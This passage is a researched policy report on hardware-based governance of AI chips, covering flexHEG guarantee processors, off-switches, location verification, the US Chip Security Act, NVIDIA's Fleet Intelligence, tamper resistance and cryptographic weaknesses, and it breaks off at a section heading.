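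Attackers would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, whereas they usually need to find only one flaw. Identical blocks could all share a flaw, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography. The signing keys remain a weakness. A thief could use them to license any number of chips, and if the authoriser lost every copy, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie suggests keeping backups in different places and requiring several parties to sign.

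### FlexHEG: a second processor that checks the first

The security blocks enforce permission but don't examine the chip's workload. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would do both by putting an auditable guarantee processor in the same protected enclosure as the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues set out the idea in 2024, and Petrie and Aarne developed the technical options for ARIA, a British government research agency.

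The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the machine. It could read the chip's instructions, the data going in and out, and snapshots of its memory. The processor could block work that broke a rule and sign a certificate for work that complied. The certificate could reveal very little, for instance only that training had stayed below a certain number of operations. The processor's design would be open source so that rival governments could check it for backdoors.

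The guarantee processor can observe data that passes through it, but if the AI chip's design is secret, the processor may have to rely on the chip's own reports about its memory and activity, which are less trustworthy. One remedy is for the processor to repeat a sample of the chip's calculations. A Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor with about 1/192 of the chip's computing power, enough to double-check one unit.

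The enclosure protects both processors from physical interference. If inspectors can visit, a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows whether someone has opened it, may be enough. Otherwise the device has to respond on its own. A battery-powered sensor could detect a break in a fine electrical mesh in the enclosure's walls, and the device would then erase its secret keys and permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. Similar enclosures already protect small cryptographic processors, but AI chips produce much more heat. Petrie and colleagues calculate that a 700-watt chip behind 2 centimetres of copper would be about 42°C hotter than the outside.

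FlexHEG could cap the size of a training run, dataset or cluster, or show that a developer had not used certain data. It could also require safety evaluations at set points during training. A developer could also encrypt a model's weights so that they run only on flexHEG chips that apply particular safeguards. The developer could then distribute the model widely without users being able to remove those safeguards. But it would not be an open-weight model in the usual sense, because users couldn't freely alter it.

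Governments could change the rules later if an agreed number of them signed the update. To keep them from tightening the rules indefinitely, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting owners return to a permanently approved minimum set of rules, such as a limit on cluster size.

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to build such a system:

| Version | Where the check runs | Main advantage | Main weakness |
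| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated | On the AI chip or its circuit board | Best access to data, hardest to bypass | Needs the chip designer's help and years of work |
| Retrofitted | On a plug-in device or replacement network card | Can be added to existing chips | Easier to separate from the AI chip |
| Firmware | On small processors already in the hardware | Quick to deploy | Limited by the chip's existing security |
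| Software | On the computer's main processor, with attestation | Quickest for outsiders to build | Can prove compliance but not enforce it |

They estimate that an integrated version would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development, once a manufacturer starts work. Adding it to all leading designs would take 1 to 4 years, and chips without it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier. Their target was large-scale deployment by 2027. Even if a manufacturer had begun when they published in April 2025, the integrated version would have missed that target by more than a year.

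This makes retrofitting attractive, and Petrie and Aarne consider the network card a strong candidate. It handles the data that chips in different machines exchange, and a company other than the chipmaker can make it, as Amazon does for its NVIDIA racks. Their rough limit for added cost is 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% where regulation requires it and 20% with high-level political support.

Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version would be feasible, but not that it could be secure enough without making chips much slower or more expensive. They didn't know whether a state could break the best enclosures. Chips also fail often, and repairs are complicated if several share one sealed box. A false alarm could destroy a working chip. Ansari adds that no published work addresses how much passing all data through the guarantee processor would slow the system. The team was building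 a prototype for under $5,000 per unit in 2024, but it wasn't meant to meet all the security requirements.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) objects more broadly to using the same chip to do the work and verify it. Improving security may then require delaying or replacing the whole AI chip, which manufacturers have commercial reasons to resist. Separate verification hardware avoids this conflict, and a retrofitted guarantee processor partly avoids it.

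### How close the proposals are to use

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on AI computing. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, while "speculative" means that there is no clear way to build it. These are some of the ratings:

| Mechanism | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| Cloud companies' usage records | Deployable now |
| Inspections of data centres | Deployable now |
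| Export controls on chips | Deployable now |
| Licences built on existing attestation | Near-term, but research needed to withstand states |
| Operation counting on the chip | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEG certificates | Needs research and development |
| Off-switches in the chip | Needs research and development |
| Connection limits in the chip | Speculative |
| Approval of each training run by several parties | Speculative |

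Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most needed to verify treaties are the least mature. These include operation counting, off-switches and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. The mechanisms that are ready now need no new chip functions. For example, software can identify AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But that result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work.

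Treaty proposals nevertheless rely on some of the immature mechanisms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Five include limits on communication between chips, four include off-switches and three include licences enforced by firmware. Seven include on-site inspectors, so most of these agreements would have some means of verification before the new hardware was ready.

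The ratings come from published research, and Ansari chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The outdated statement about confidential computing probably made the rating for attestation too pessimistic. That statement doesn't affect the ratings for operation counting or off-switches, which still lack working prototypes.

### What a chip can't tell

A chip can count the operations used to produce an answer and help prove which program produced it, but neither the count nor the proof shows whether the answer is harmful. The machine would have to run a content check, such as a classifier, to detect harm, and that check would miss the same kinds of harmful content as a filter on a provider's servers.

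Petrie and colleagues accept that more ambitious rules might require running a large AI model locally. That model might have to run on the AI chip under inspection, with the guarantee processor repeating random steps to catch cheating. A guarantee processor that is 1/192 of a chip, or about 0.5%, probably couldn't run such a model alone. Even Anthropic's efficient filter needs about 1% of the computing that runs its model, though the comparison is rough.

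Attestation could prove that a machine had loaded a particular filter before it received the key to a model's weights. This would be useful to a developer whose model runs on other companies' machines. But attestation would succeed just as well for a useless filter as for a good one.

A chip could also refuse to run altered weights. It would compute a fingerprint of the weights, which changes if any weight changes, and check it against an approved list. This would block a model whose user had fine-tuned away its refusals. But harmless fine-tuning changes the fingerprint too, so the chip would reject a model that a company had fine-tuned on its own documents until someone had tested and approved it.

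Most proposals for hardware controls govern the scale of training, the location of chips or permission to use them, rather than what a model says or does. O'Gara and colleagues cover four mechanisms: verifiable training and use, cluster configuration, location checks and offline licensing. The first comes closest to checking a model's behavior, because it could let auditors evaluate a model without seeing its weights. The auditors would still have to decide what to test and what counts as a failure.

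The proposals also do little about people who run downloaded models at home. O'Gara and colleagues want to target the few developers at the frontier, and estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres were less than 0.00025% of all chips made in 2023. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis. The proposals are better suited to dealing with a company or state that wants to train a frontier model in secret, because it would need thousands of the chips they cover.

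## Can a chip's location be checked, and will the law require it?

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and several other countries, but US officials have no reliable way to find out where a chip is after it is sold. A location check is the hardware check closest to becoming law. It also requires much less of the hardware than counting operations or inspecting a workload, because the chip only has to prove its identity and reply quickly.

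### How travel time limits distance

Most proposals use landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a new random number, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The chip proves its identity by signing the number and returning it. The landmark times the exchange, and because nothing travels faster than light, the time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance.

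Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip within 4 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond, so the signal covered at most 1,200 km there and back, which puts the chip within 600 km. A reply from mainland China, roughly 2,000 km away, would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip can't be there. It could still be in Malaysia, since Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km away.

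A slow reply doesn't show that a chip is far away, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route and an operator can add any amount of delay. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) gives average round trips of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and about 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is near a permitted place but can't show that it is in a forbidden one.

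Brass and Aarne also describe a chip that a Japanese company has installed in Tokyo, with the nearest landmark in Osaka. A signal takes about 4.7 milliseconds each way. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka and can't plausibly be in China. If the company had secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal would take about 24.2 milliseconds, and the chip could be up to 4,848 km from Osaka. Both Shanghai and Tokyo are within that range, so a regulator would have a reason to investigate but no proof of smuggling.

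The result depends on which speed the regulator assumes. Radio and satellite links can be faster than fibre, but no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum. If the regulator assumes that speed, the Tokyo chip could be up to 1,400 km from Osaka. That range includes Shanghai, so an honest owner would fail the test. After trying real ping times, Brass and Aarne expected this strict limit to fail to confirm honest locations quite often, perhaps more than half the time. Using a closer landmark, in this case one in Tokyo, would fix this.

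GPS is far more precise, but its signals often don't reach chips inside data centres, and researchers have faked them for about $200.

### Tests and costs

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that researchers have already built a rudimentary location check for NVIDIA's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the demonstration used Google's cloud servers, so a working system might not need its own network of machines.

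*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports more detailed measurements. The researchers rented machines with AI chips and timed signals to them from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement probes. The timings placed a machine with a B200, a recent Blackwell chip, within 44 km of the data centre its provider had named. The nearest probe received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which alone put the machine within 79 km of that probe. A machine with an older V100 had no reliable probe that close and could be placed only within 270 km. For both machines, the timings ruled out all 11 false locations the researchers tested. In another test, which used 30 reference points farther away, the tightest limit was 3,168 km, and the timings were as consistent with Reykjavik as with the claimed site in Sofia.

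The providers in these tests weren't known to be hiding anything, so the results are evidence that the method is accurate but little evidence that it resists cheating. The timed replies also came from the machines' network connections and weren't signed by a key inside the chip. Alpay and Alpay propose tying the evidence to a particular chip with a fingerprint based on tiny differences in how quickly each part of the chip reaches its memory. This fingerprint barely changed during six hours at full load.

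Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, with several dozen landmarks at most. Avellar and Grunewald's estimate is higher, at under $1 million for the firmware plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. That range matches Transformer's account of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. Most of the cost therefore depends on the number of landmarks, which also determines how often honest owners fail the check.

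### Ways around the check

Smugglers can't make signals travel faster than light, but they can attack other parts of the system. If someone copied the private key out of a smuggled chip, a computer in Singapore could answer in its place. O'Gara and colleagues list protecting these keys from the chips' owners as an open research question. An attacker could also take over landmarks and falsify their measurements. Brass and Aarne cite research in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km.

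An unsigned outline with the same title as their paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors and suggests a way to reduce false alarms. The landmarks would time signals to one another and calculate a realistic distance limit for each region. They would flag a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days. But a limit based on ordinary internet traffic is easier to cheat than one based on the speed of light. Someone with a private fibre line, free of congestion and detours, could make a chip appear closer to a landmark than it is.

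The simplest way to evade a location check is to keep the chip from responding. A chip in a warehouse or on a ship can't respond, and Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit. Some secure data centres also keep their machines off the internet for good reasons. A regulator can therefore infer very little from a missing response unless somebody keeps a register of which chips should respond and from where. With such a register, smugglers would have to obtain chips registered close to their true location, which is much harder in large numbers.

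Brass and Aarne compare an imperfect check to a spam filter, which is useful even though a skilled sender can get past it. The comparison seems fair for resellers and shell companies that want to avoid attention. The check would mainly add cost and trouble for a government that doesn't mind being caught.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the US Senate in May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the House version (*Chip Security Act*, 2025) on 15 May. An early text from the House Select Committee on China defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly, as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. A later draft, published by the House Rules Committee, added examples, starting with periodic on-site audits. In August 2025 an amendment on the House Rules Committee's site proposed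 a mechanism that "permits location verification".

On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025). The chairman's main reason was to be confident that exported chips don't end up with the Chinese military, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

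The approved text requires a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, and it lets the Secretary of Commerce choose the method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, counts about four options, including on-site audits and timed signals from the chip, and reads the bill as requiring only one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, also mentions certification by a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips. Data centres without an internet connection could use audits or certification. Exporters might therefore comply without any chip reporting its location, although people often describe the bill as a chip-tracking law.

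Rehman compares the deadlines in the two versions:

| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Commerce must set rules for reporting diversion or tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Commerce must assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
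| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, exporters might not need basic mechanisms until December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030.

The reporting rule could cause problems if chips are located with timed signals. When a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, companies would have a reasonable time to check or repair it before they had to tell the Commerce Department. If a strict timing test failed for half of honest owners, the department would receive many reports about chips that never moved. Closer landmarks and repeated measurements would therefore be as important for limiting the department's workload as for catching smugglers.

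According to a passage the Action Fund quotes from the 2025 text, nothing in the Act requires mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) A manufacturer could apparently still add one voluntarily, although the Action Fund describes the passage as an explicit ban. Unlike an operating licence that expires, the location check would report where a chip is without affecting how it runs.

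### Arguments over the bill

Supporters point first to the scale of smuggling. The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. At those prices, the highest cost estimate for a year of landmark servers equals the price of roughly 300 chips. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips had reached China in three months. It also reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion.

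The Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups wrote to the House committee in July 2025 to oppose tracking requirements they called "burdensome". They wanted a full technical feasibility review before any legislation and warned that the measures might cost too much without achieving their goals. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22 because the associations oppose deployment and then treat the lack of deployment as evidence against the technology.

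NVIDIA has described software-based location checks as "technically feasible to develop", according to the Action Fund. In November 2026, MIT Technology Review reported (summarized by Newsroom America) that NVIDIA had also privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that its tracking requirements were technically doable. The associations' doubts about worldwide use are more reasonable than doubts about whether the method works at all. O'Gara and colleagues also consider scaling the method to millions of chips an unsolved problem.

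Some engineers object to the cost of location features. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes a director at the chipmaker Infineon, whose 2020 analysis found that embedding location tracking would raise the cost of a microcontroller from $2 to $5. That increase would be prohibitive for a cheap chip, but it has little bearing on AI chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars and already contain the necessary keys.

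Critics object that foreign buyers may distrust a chip that reports its location and turn to competitors such as Huawei. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of NVIDIA's chips. Supporters reply that the check collects less information than data centres already gather about power use and temperature. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes one supporter, Burga, as saying the check would reveal nothing about a customer's work, "not even where exactly the chip is". Supporters also expect the US to approve more exports if it can check where chips go, though that depends on later government decisions.

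Rehman, who acknowledges lacking legal experience, thinks the bill is too weak. Rehman objects to the word "periodic" because an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move equipment beforehand. Rehman also objects that the bill allows, but doesn't require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it. The second objection seems more serious because location checks depend so much on such a record.

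Inspectors can also be fooled when they visit. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers stood in for equipment that had already left for China. One defendant impersonated an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the machines run. A stronger test would have a powered-on chip sign a message, which a dummy server could not do.

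They also propose asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A chip in China would be hard to return in time. This would catch some smuggling without network measurements, but the government would need a register of chips to choose from and trained staff to examine the chips sent in. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has too few resources for its existing checks.

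### The bill's position in December 2026

The Chip Security Act may pass as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to add three export-control measures to the bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

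Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report calling this a significant endorsement. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to the plan and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. The combined text had not been released by 4 December, though Bloomberg expected it as soon as that week, so the final wording may differ from the version the House committee approved in March.

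Another measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban would give smugglers more reason to supply those chips, which would make location checks more useful. Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer in 2025 that such checks make sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips.

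### Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require neocloud companies outside the US, newer firms that rent out AI computing power, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The company says customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes it as combining data from the servers with communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised locations.

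This is a considerable change from NVIDIA's original plan, in which the location feature was an optional service that customers would install themselves, according to TechInformed, relaying a Reuters report. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covered a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Martin's (2026) *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* says the requirement came while NVIDIA was under scrutiny over Huang's ties to an executive whose former employer US authorities are investigating for chip smuggling.

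Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, fewer than the estimated number smuggled into China in 2024. It shows the technology can work for customers who cooperate. Smugglers have no reason to install it, so its main benefit will be revealing which chips have never reported or have stopped. NVIDIA also says it will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

### Renting chips from abroad

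A Chinese company can use chips without smuggling them by renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia. Every chip there would pass a location check because it is where its owner says it is, but the check doesn't show who is using the chip.

On 16 November 2026, Dille (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* on a new Commerce Department rule covering this kind of remote access. Martin explains that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the department considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The rule is meant to stop Chinese customers from using data centres in third countries to get around export restrictions.

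NVIDIA is applying the rule worldwide and wants Congress to give it a firmer legal basis. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the hardware supplier International Computer Concepts, which has a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another compliance requirement. He was willing to promise that customers would install Fleet Intelligence if that helped them get approval. The software could confirm that the chips had stayed in Malaysia, but licensing officials would still have to find out who was renting them.

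## How well would checks in hardware resist tampering, and how much computing would they cover?

A location check only requires a chip to sign its replies, but a check that counts operations or switches a chip off must keep working while the chip is in a building run by an owner who may want to remove the check. How strong the check must be depends on who the owner is and how many chips they need to alter.

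### Companies, private groups and states

Ansari separates three kinds of attacker. A company that wants to avoid licence fees or reporting would mostly attack the software. It might look for weaknesses in how the chip starts up, or rearrange its computing work so that a monitor misclassifies it. Signed firmware and secure boot can in principle counter these attacks. Petrie and Aarne add that the company also has to hide the attempt from its own staff, any of whom might report it. But such a secret doesn't always come out quickly. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees were involved in modifying cars to cheat emissions tests.

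A well-funded private group in a permissive country can also attack the chip physically, using commercially available equipment that extracts keys from small circuits. This is a problem for Petrie's off-switch design. Ansari thinks its 40,000-transistor security blocks leave little room for the protections that smartcards and payment terminals need. FlexHEG's enclosure can concentrate the protection in one place, but an attacker then has only one barrier to get through.

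A state can take a chip apart in a specialised laboratory and edit its circuits. Ansari considers this implausible for thousands of chips because each one needs separate work. A backdoor added during design or manufacture is more serious because every chip in the production run would have it. Petrie and Aarne expect that states subject to verification under a treaty might help design and make the hardware, which could let them insert a subtle flaw.

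The number of chips an attacker must compromise matters as much as their skill. Someone stealing a model's weights may need to compromise only one device, while a state evading licences on a frontier training cluster would have to alter thousands. But an attacker who finds a software flaw may be able to use it on every chip they own.

### Why protected processors keep getting broken

Trusted execution environments are the closest thing in wide use to the proposed hardware checks, and researchers have broken them repeatedly. Intel introduced one, SGX, in 2015. Foreshadow, an attack published in 2018, could read SGX's protected area and recover the keys a machine uses for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report that a machine is running approved software when it isn't. Plundervolt (2019) corrupted calculations inside the protected area, and SGAxe (2020) recovered attestation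 keys again.

Intel released updates against these attacks and later dropped SGX from new consumer processors but kept it in server chips. New attacks kept appearing partly because the protected area shares a processor with untrusted programs. The shared circuits were built for speed, and secrets can leave traces in them. An update that removes one kind of trace may leave others.

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 needed physical access to the machine but only cheap equipment. A team led by KU Leuven in Belgium developed Battering RAM, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University worked on the other two.

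| Attack | Cost of equipment | What it affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, on machines with older memory |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, on machines with older memory |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, on machines with current memory |

TEE.fail also undermined NVIDIA's confidential computing without breaking into the AI chip itself. The researchers stole attestation keys from the main processor, which let them make unprotected work appear protected.

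Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA said that physical controls reduce the risk. In chip governance, however, the party under suspicion may run those controls.

At these prices, Ansari's expectation that companies would mostly stick to software attacks looks optimistic. But the 2025 attacks exploited memory outside the main processor, and an AI chip's main memory is harder to reach because it is inside the same package as the chip. The attacks are therefore strong evidence against trusting today's attestation from hardware in its owner's locked building, but weaker evidence about a purpose-built enclosure.

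### Evidence of tampering, backed by inspection

Given this record, Ansari argues for tamper-evident hardware rather than hardware that nobody can open. This would follow the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA compares the material a state has declared with what is there, and also uses inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. A state could still break the rules, but would run a considerable risk of being caught.

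Inspectors could detect tampering with chips by using seals that show interference, a register of devices and random inspections. Suppose a state has secretly opened 1,000 of its 100,000 chips. If inspectors can always recognise a broken seal, examining 300 chips at random gives them about a 95% chance of finding at least one that has been opened. If the state has opened only ten, the chance is about 3%. Inspection therefore works much better against secret training on a large cluster, which would involve opening many chips, than against the theft of one model's weights, which might involve opening only a few.

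Petrie and Aarne also distinguish between covert and overt violations. A tamper-evident seal deters a state that wants others to believe it is complying, but would not stop one that leaves the treaty openly and assigns thousands of experts to disabling the checks. A rule about future use therefore needs a self-disabling enclosure like the one proposed for flexHEG.

The nuclear comparison has other limits, several of which Ansari acknowledges. Nuclear material is radioactive, so detectors can find it at a border, but chips give off no such signal. Weights can also be copied, so an inspector who finds a broken seal a month late can't retrieve a model that the chip helped to train. The IAEA works with the consent of member states, and some governments may refuse to let a rival's inspectors into their data centres.

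Petrie and Aarne also cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an imperfect agreement that made cheating harder through inspections. This is a poor example, because the convention has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing it. If anything, that history shows how much a tamper-evident seal depends on inspectors being allowed to check it.

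### The Clipper chip

The US government has tried before to put a check that buyers might not want into hardware. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Officials worried that criminals would adopt encryption the police couldn't break, so two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of each chip's unique key. With legal authorisation, police could obtain both halves and listen to the calls.

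The chip was tamper-resistant and its encryption method was secret. But in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the encryption while making the police's access useless. The weakness was in the rules for exchanging messages, so users didn't need to open the chip. The larger problem was that few people wanted to buy the chip. Other encryption products came without a government key, some as free software, and by 1996 the plan had effectively failed.

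The Clipper chip is a poor comparison for AI chips mainly because AI chips have fewer alternatives. Anyone could copy encryption software, but a company that wants to train a frontier model can't download a substitute for thousands of advanced chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Buyers would find it hard to avoid a requirement imposed on those suppliers, though avoiding it would become easier as other suppliers' chips improved. Foreign governments also have the same reason to distrust a key held by the US government as Clipper's critics did.

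### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

In February 2021, NVIDIA launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners had been buying up graphics cards, and NVIDIA wanted more cards to reach gamers. It described the limiter's protection as a secure handshake between the chip, its firmware and the driver, which is the software that controls the card.

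Within weeks, NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit. That May, NVIDIA extended a revised limiter to other cards. Developers of mining software gradually recovered the lost speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the affected cards. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, which left the limiter without a purpose.

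The limiter had to recognise one kind of calculation among many permitted ones, and programmers could keep changing their software until the limiter failed to detect it. A rule that lets AI chips run scientific simulations but not large training runs would face the same difficulty. An expiring licence would avoid this problem because it stops all work once it expires.

The owners of mining cards also differed from the owners of AI chips. Millions of people had mining cards at home, earned money by getting around the limit, and faced no inspections. A company with 10,000 AI chips has more to lose if caught and can't easily hide its purchases or electricity use. But the accidental driver release is relevant to any check that depends on signed software, because the manufacturer can sign faulty software by mistake.

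### Cryptography that can't be replaced

Licences, firmware and attestation all depend on digital signatures, and some of the mathematics behind internet security now looks weaker. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that both companies had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so correcting a programming error won't remove them. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so the statement doesn't show whether any particular AI chip is affected. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which were designed to withstand quantum computers.

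A website can switch to another cryptographic algorithm through a software update, but a chip may have its signature check, or the public key it relies on, built permanently into its circuits. If someone learned to forge the signatures the chip accepts, they could install their own firmware or issue their own licences. A fix signed the same way wouldn't restore trust, because the attacker could sign updates too. Ansari notes that replacing an outdated algorithm fixed in hardware means replacing the hardware.

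Petrie's off-switches would have this problem even without the December findings. Their security blocks check licences with ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves, and the public key is wired in. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) lists ECDSA among the methods that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. It adds that post-quantum methods often need larger keys and different computing resources. A block of 40,000 transistors would probably need redesigning to use one, and blocks already in chips couldn't be changed.

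Building in one of the new standards would not end the problem. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that separate research by Anthropic slightly weakened the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic sees no practical break but is now somewhat less confident in their long-term security. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a newer signature scheme, but affected no system in production.

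In its advice of 2 December, as Otto describes it, the NSA considers the ability to replace cryptography as important as its strength. The NSA tells organisations to identify equipment they can't patch. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, also includes hardware and firmware among the things that should be able to change algorithms.

This advice conflicts somewhat with tamper resistance. Petrie wired the key in permanently so that an attacker couldn't substitute another, and a chip that can accept a new algorithm has an update route that someone could attack. One compromise is to require two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, so that breaking one isn't enough. This would take more space on the chip but give the manufacturer time to respond.

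Moody and colleagues write that new cryptographic standards have historically taken 10 to 20 years to come into full use. AI chips could adopt new algorithms sooner through new designs, because frontier developers replace their chips much faster than that. Older chips would still use the old algorithms.

### Chips already sold

Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. It had traced only 15% of all the chips to specific buildings. That search covered large facilities and relied on public sources, so a government could find more.

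Satellite surveillance can reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site just below that size could still reach the EU's training threshold within weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the monitoring of declared sites or the tracking of new chips does.

Chips with new hardware checks would take years to displace these chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop the checks and another 4 years for them to spread widely enough. If work began now, they would reach that point some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A mandate is possible because chipmaking is concentrated, but that concentration erodes by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and around 2036 in the optimistic one.

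A forecaster's essay, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, gives similar dates. It estimates that wide use of fully tamper-proof chips could become feasible between 2032 and 2037, and that wide use of tamper-evident devices fitted to existing chips could become feasible between 2029 and 2033 if inspectors check them. Both estimates assume substantial funding and cooperation from chipmakers, and the forecaster found no active flexHEG projects. Governments could also order owners to scrap their old chips, but that would be very expensive.

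Growth in computing would make today's chips less of a problem. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the total computing power of installed NVIDIA chips grows about 2.3-fold a year. If that continued for four years, today's chips would provide less than 4% of the total. They would matter little in a race to build the largest model, but they would still perform as many operations as they do now, and a developer might by then need far fewer to reach a given level of ability.

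A US rule can't require Chinese companies such as Huawei to add checks to chips they design and make in China, so covering those chips would take an agreement with China or inspections there. Ansari found conflicting assessments of how close Chinese chips are to the frontier, ranging from generations behind in key areas to near parity with recent Western designs. Strict controls may speed up the development of alternatives, according to a game-theoretic study that Ansari cites.

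### Why fixed limits on operations lose force

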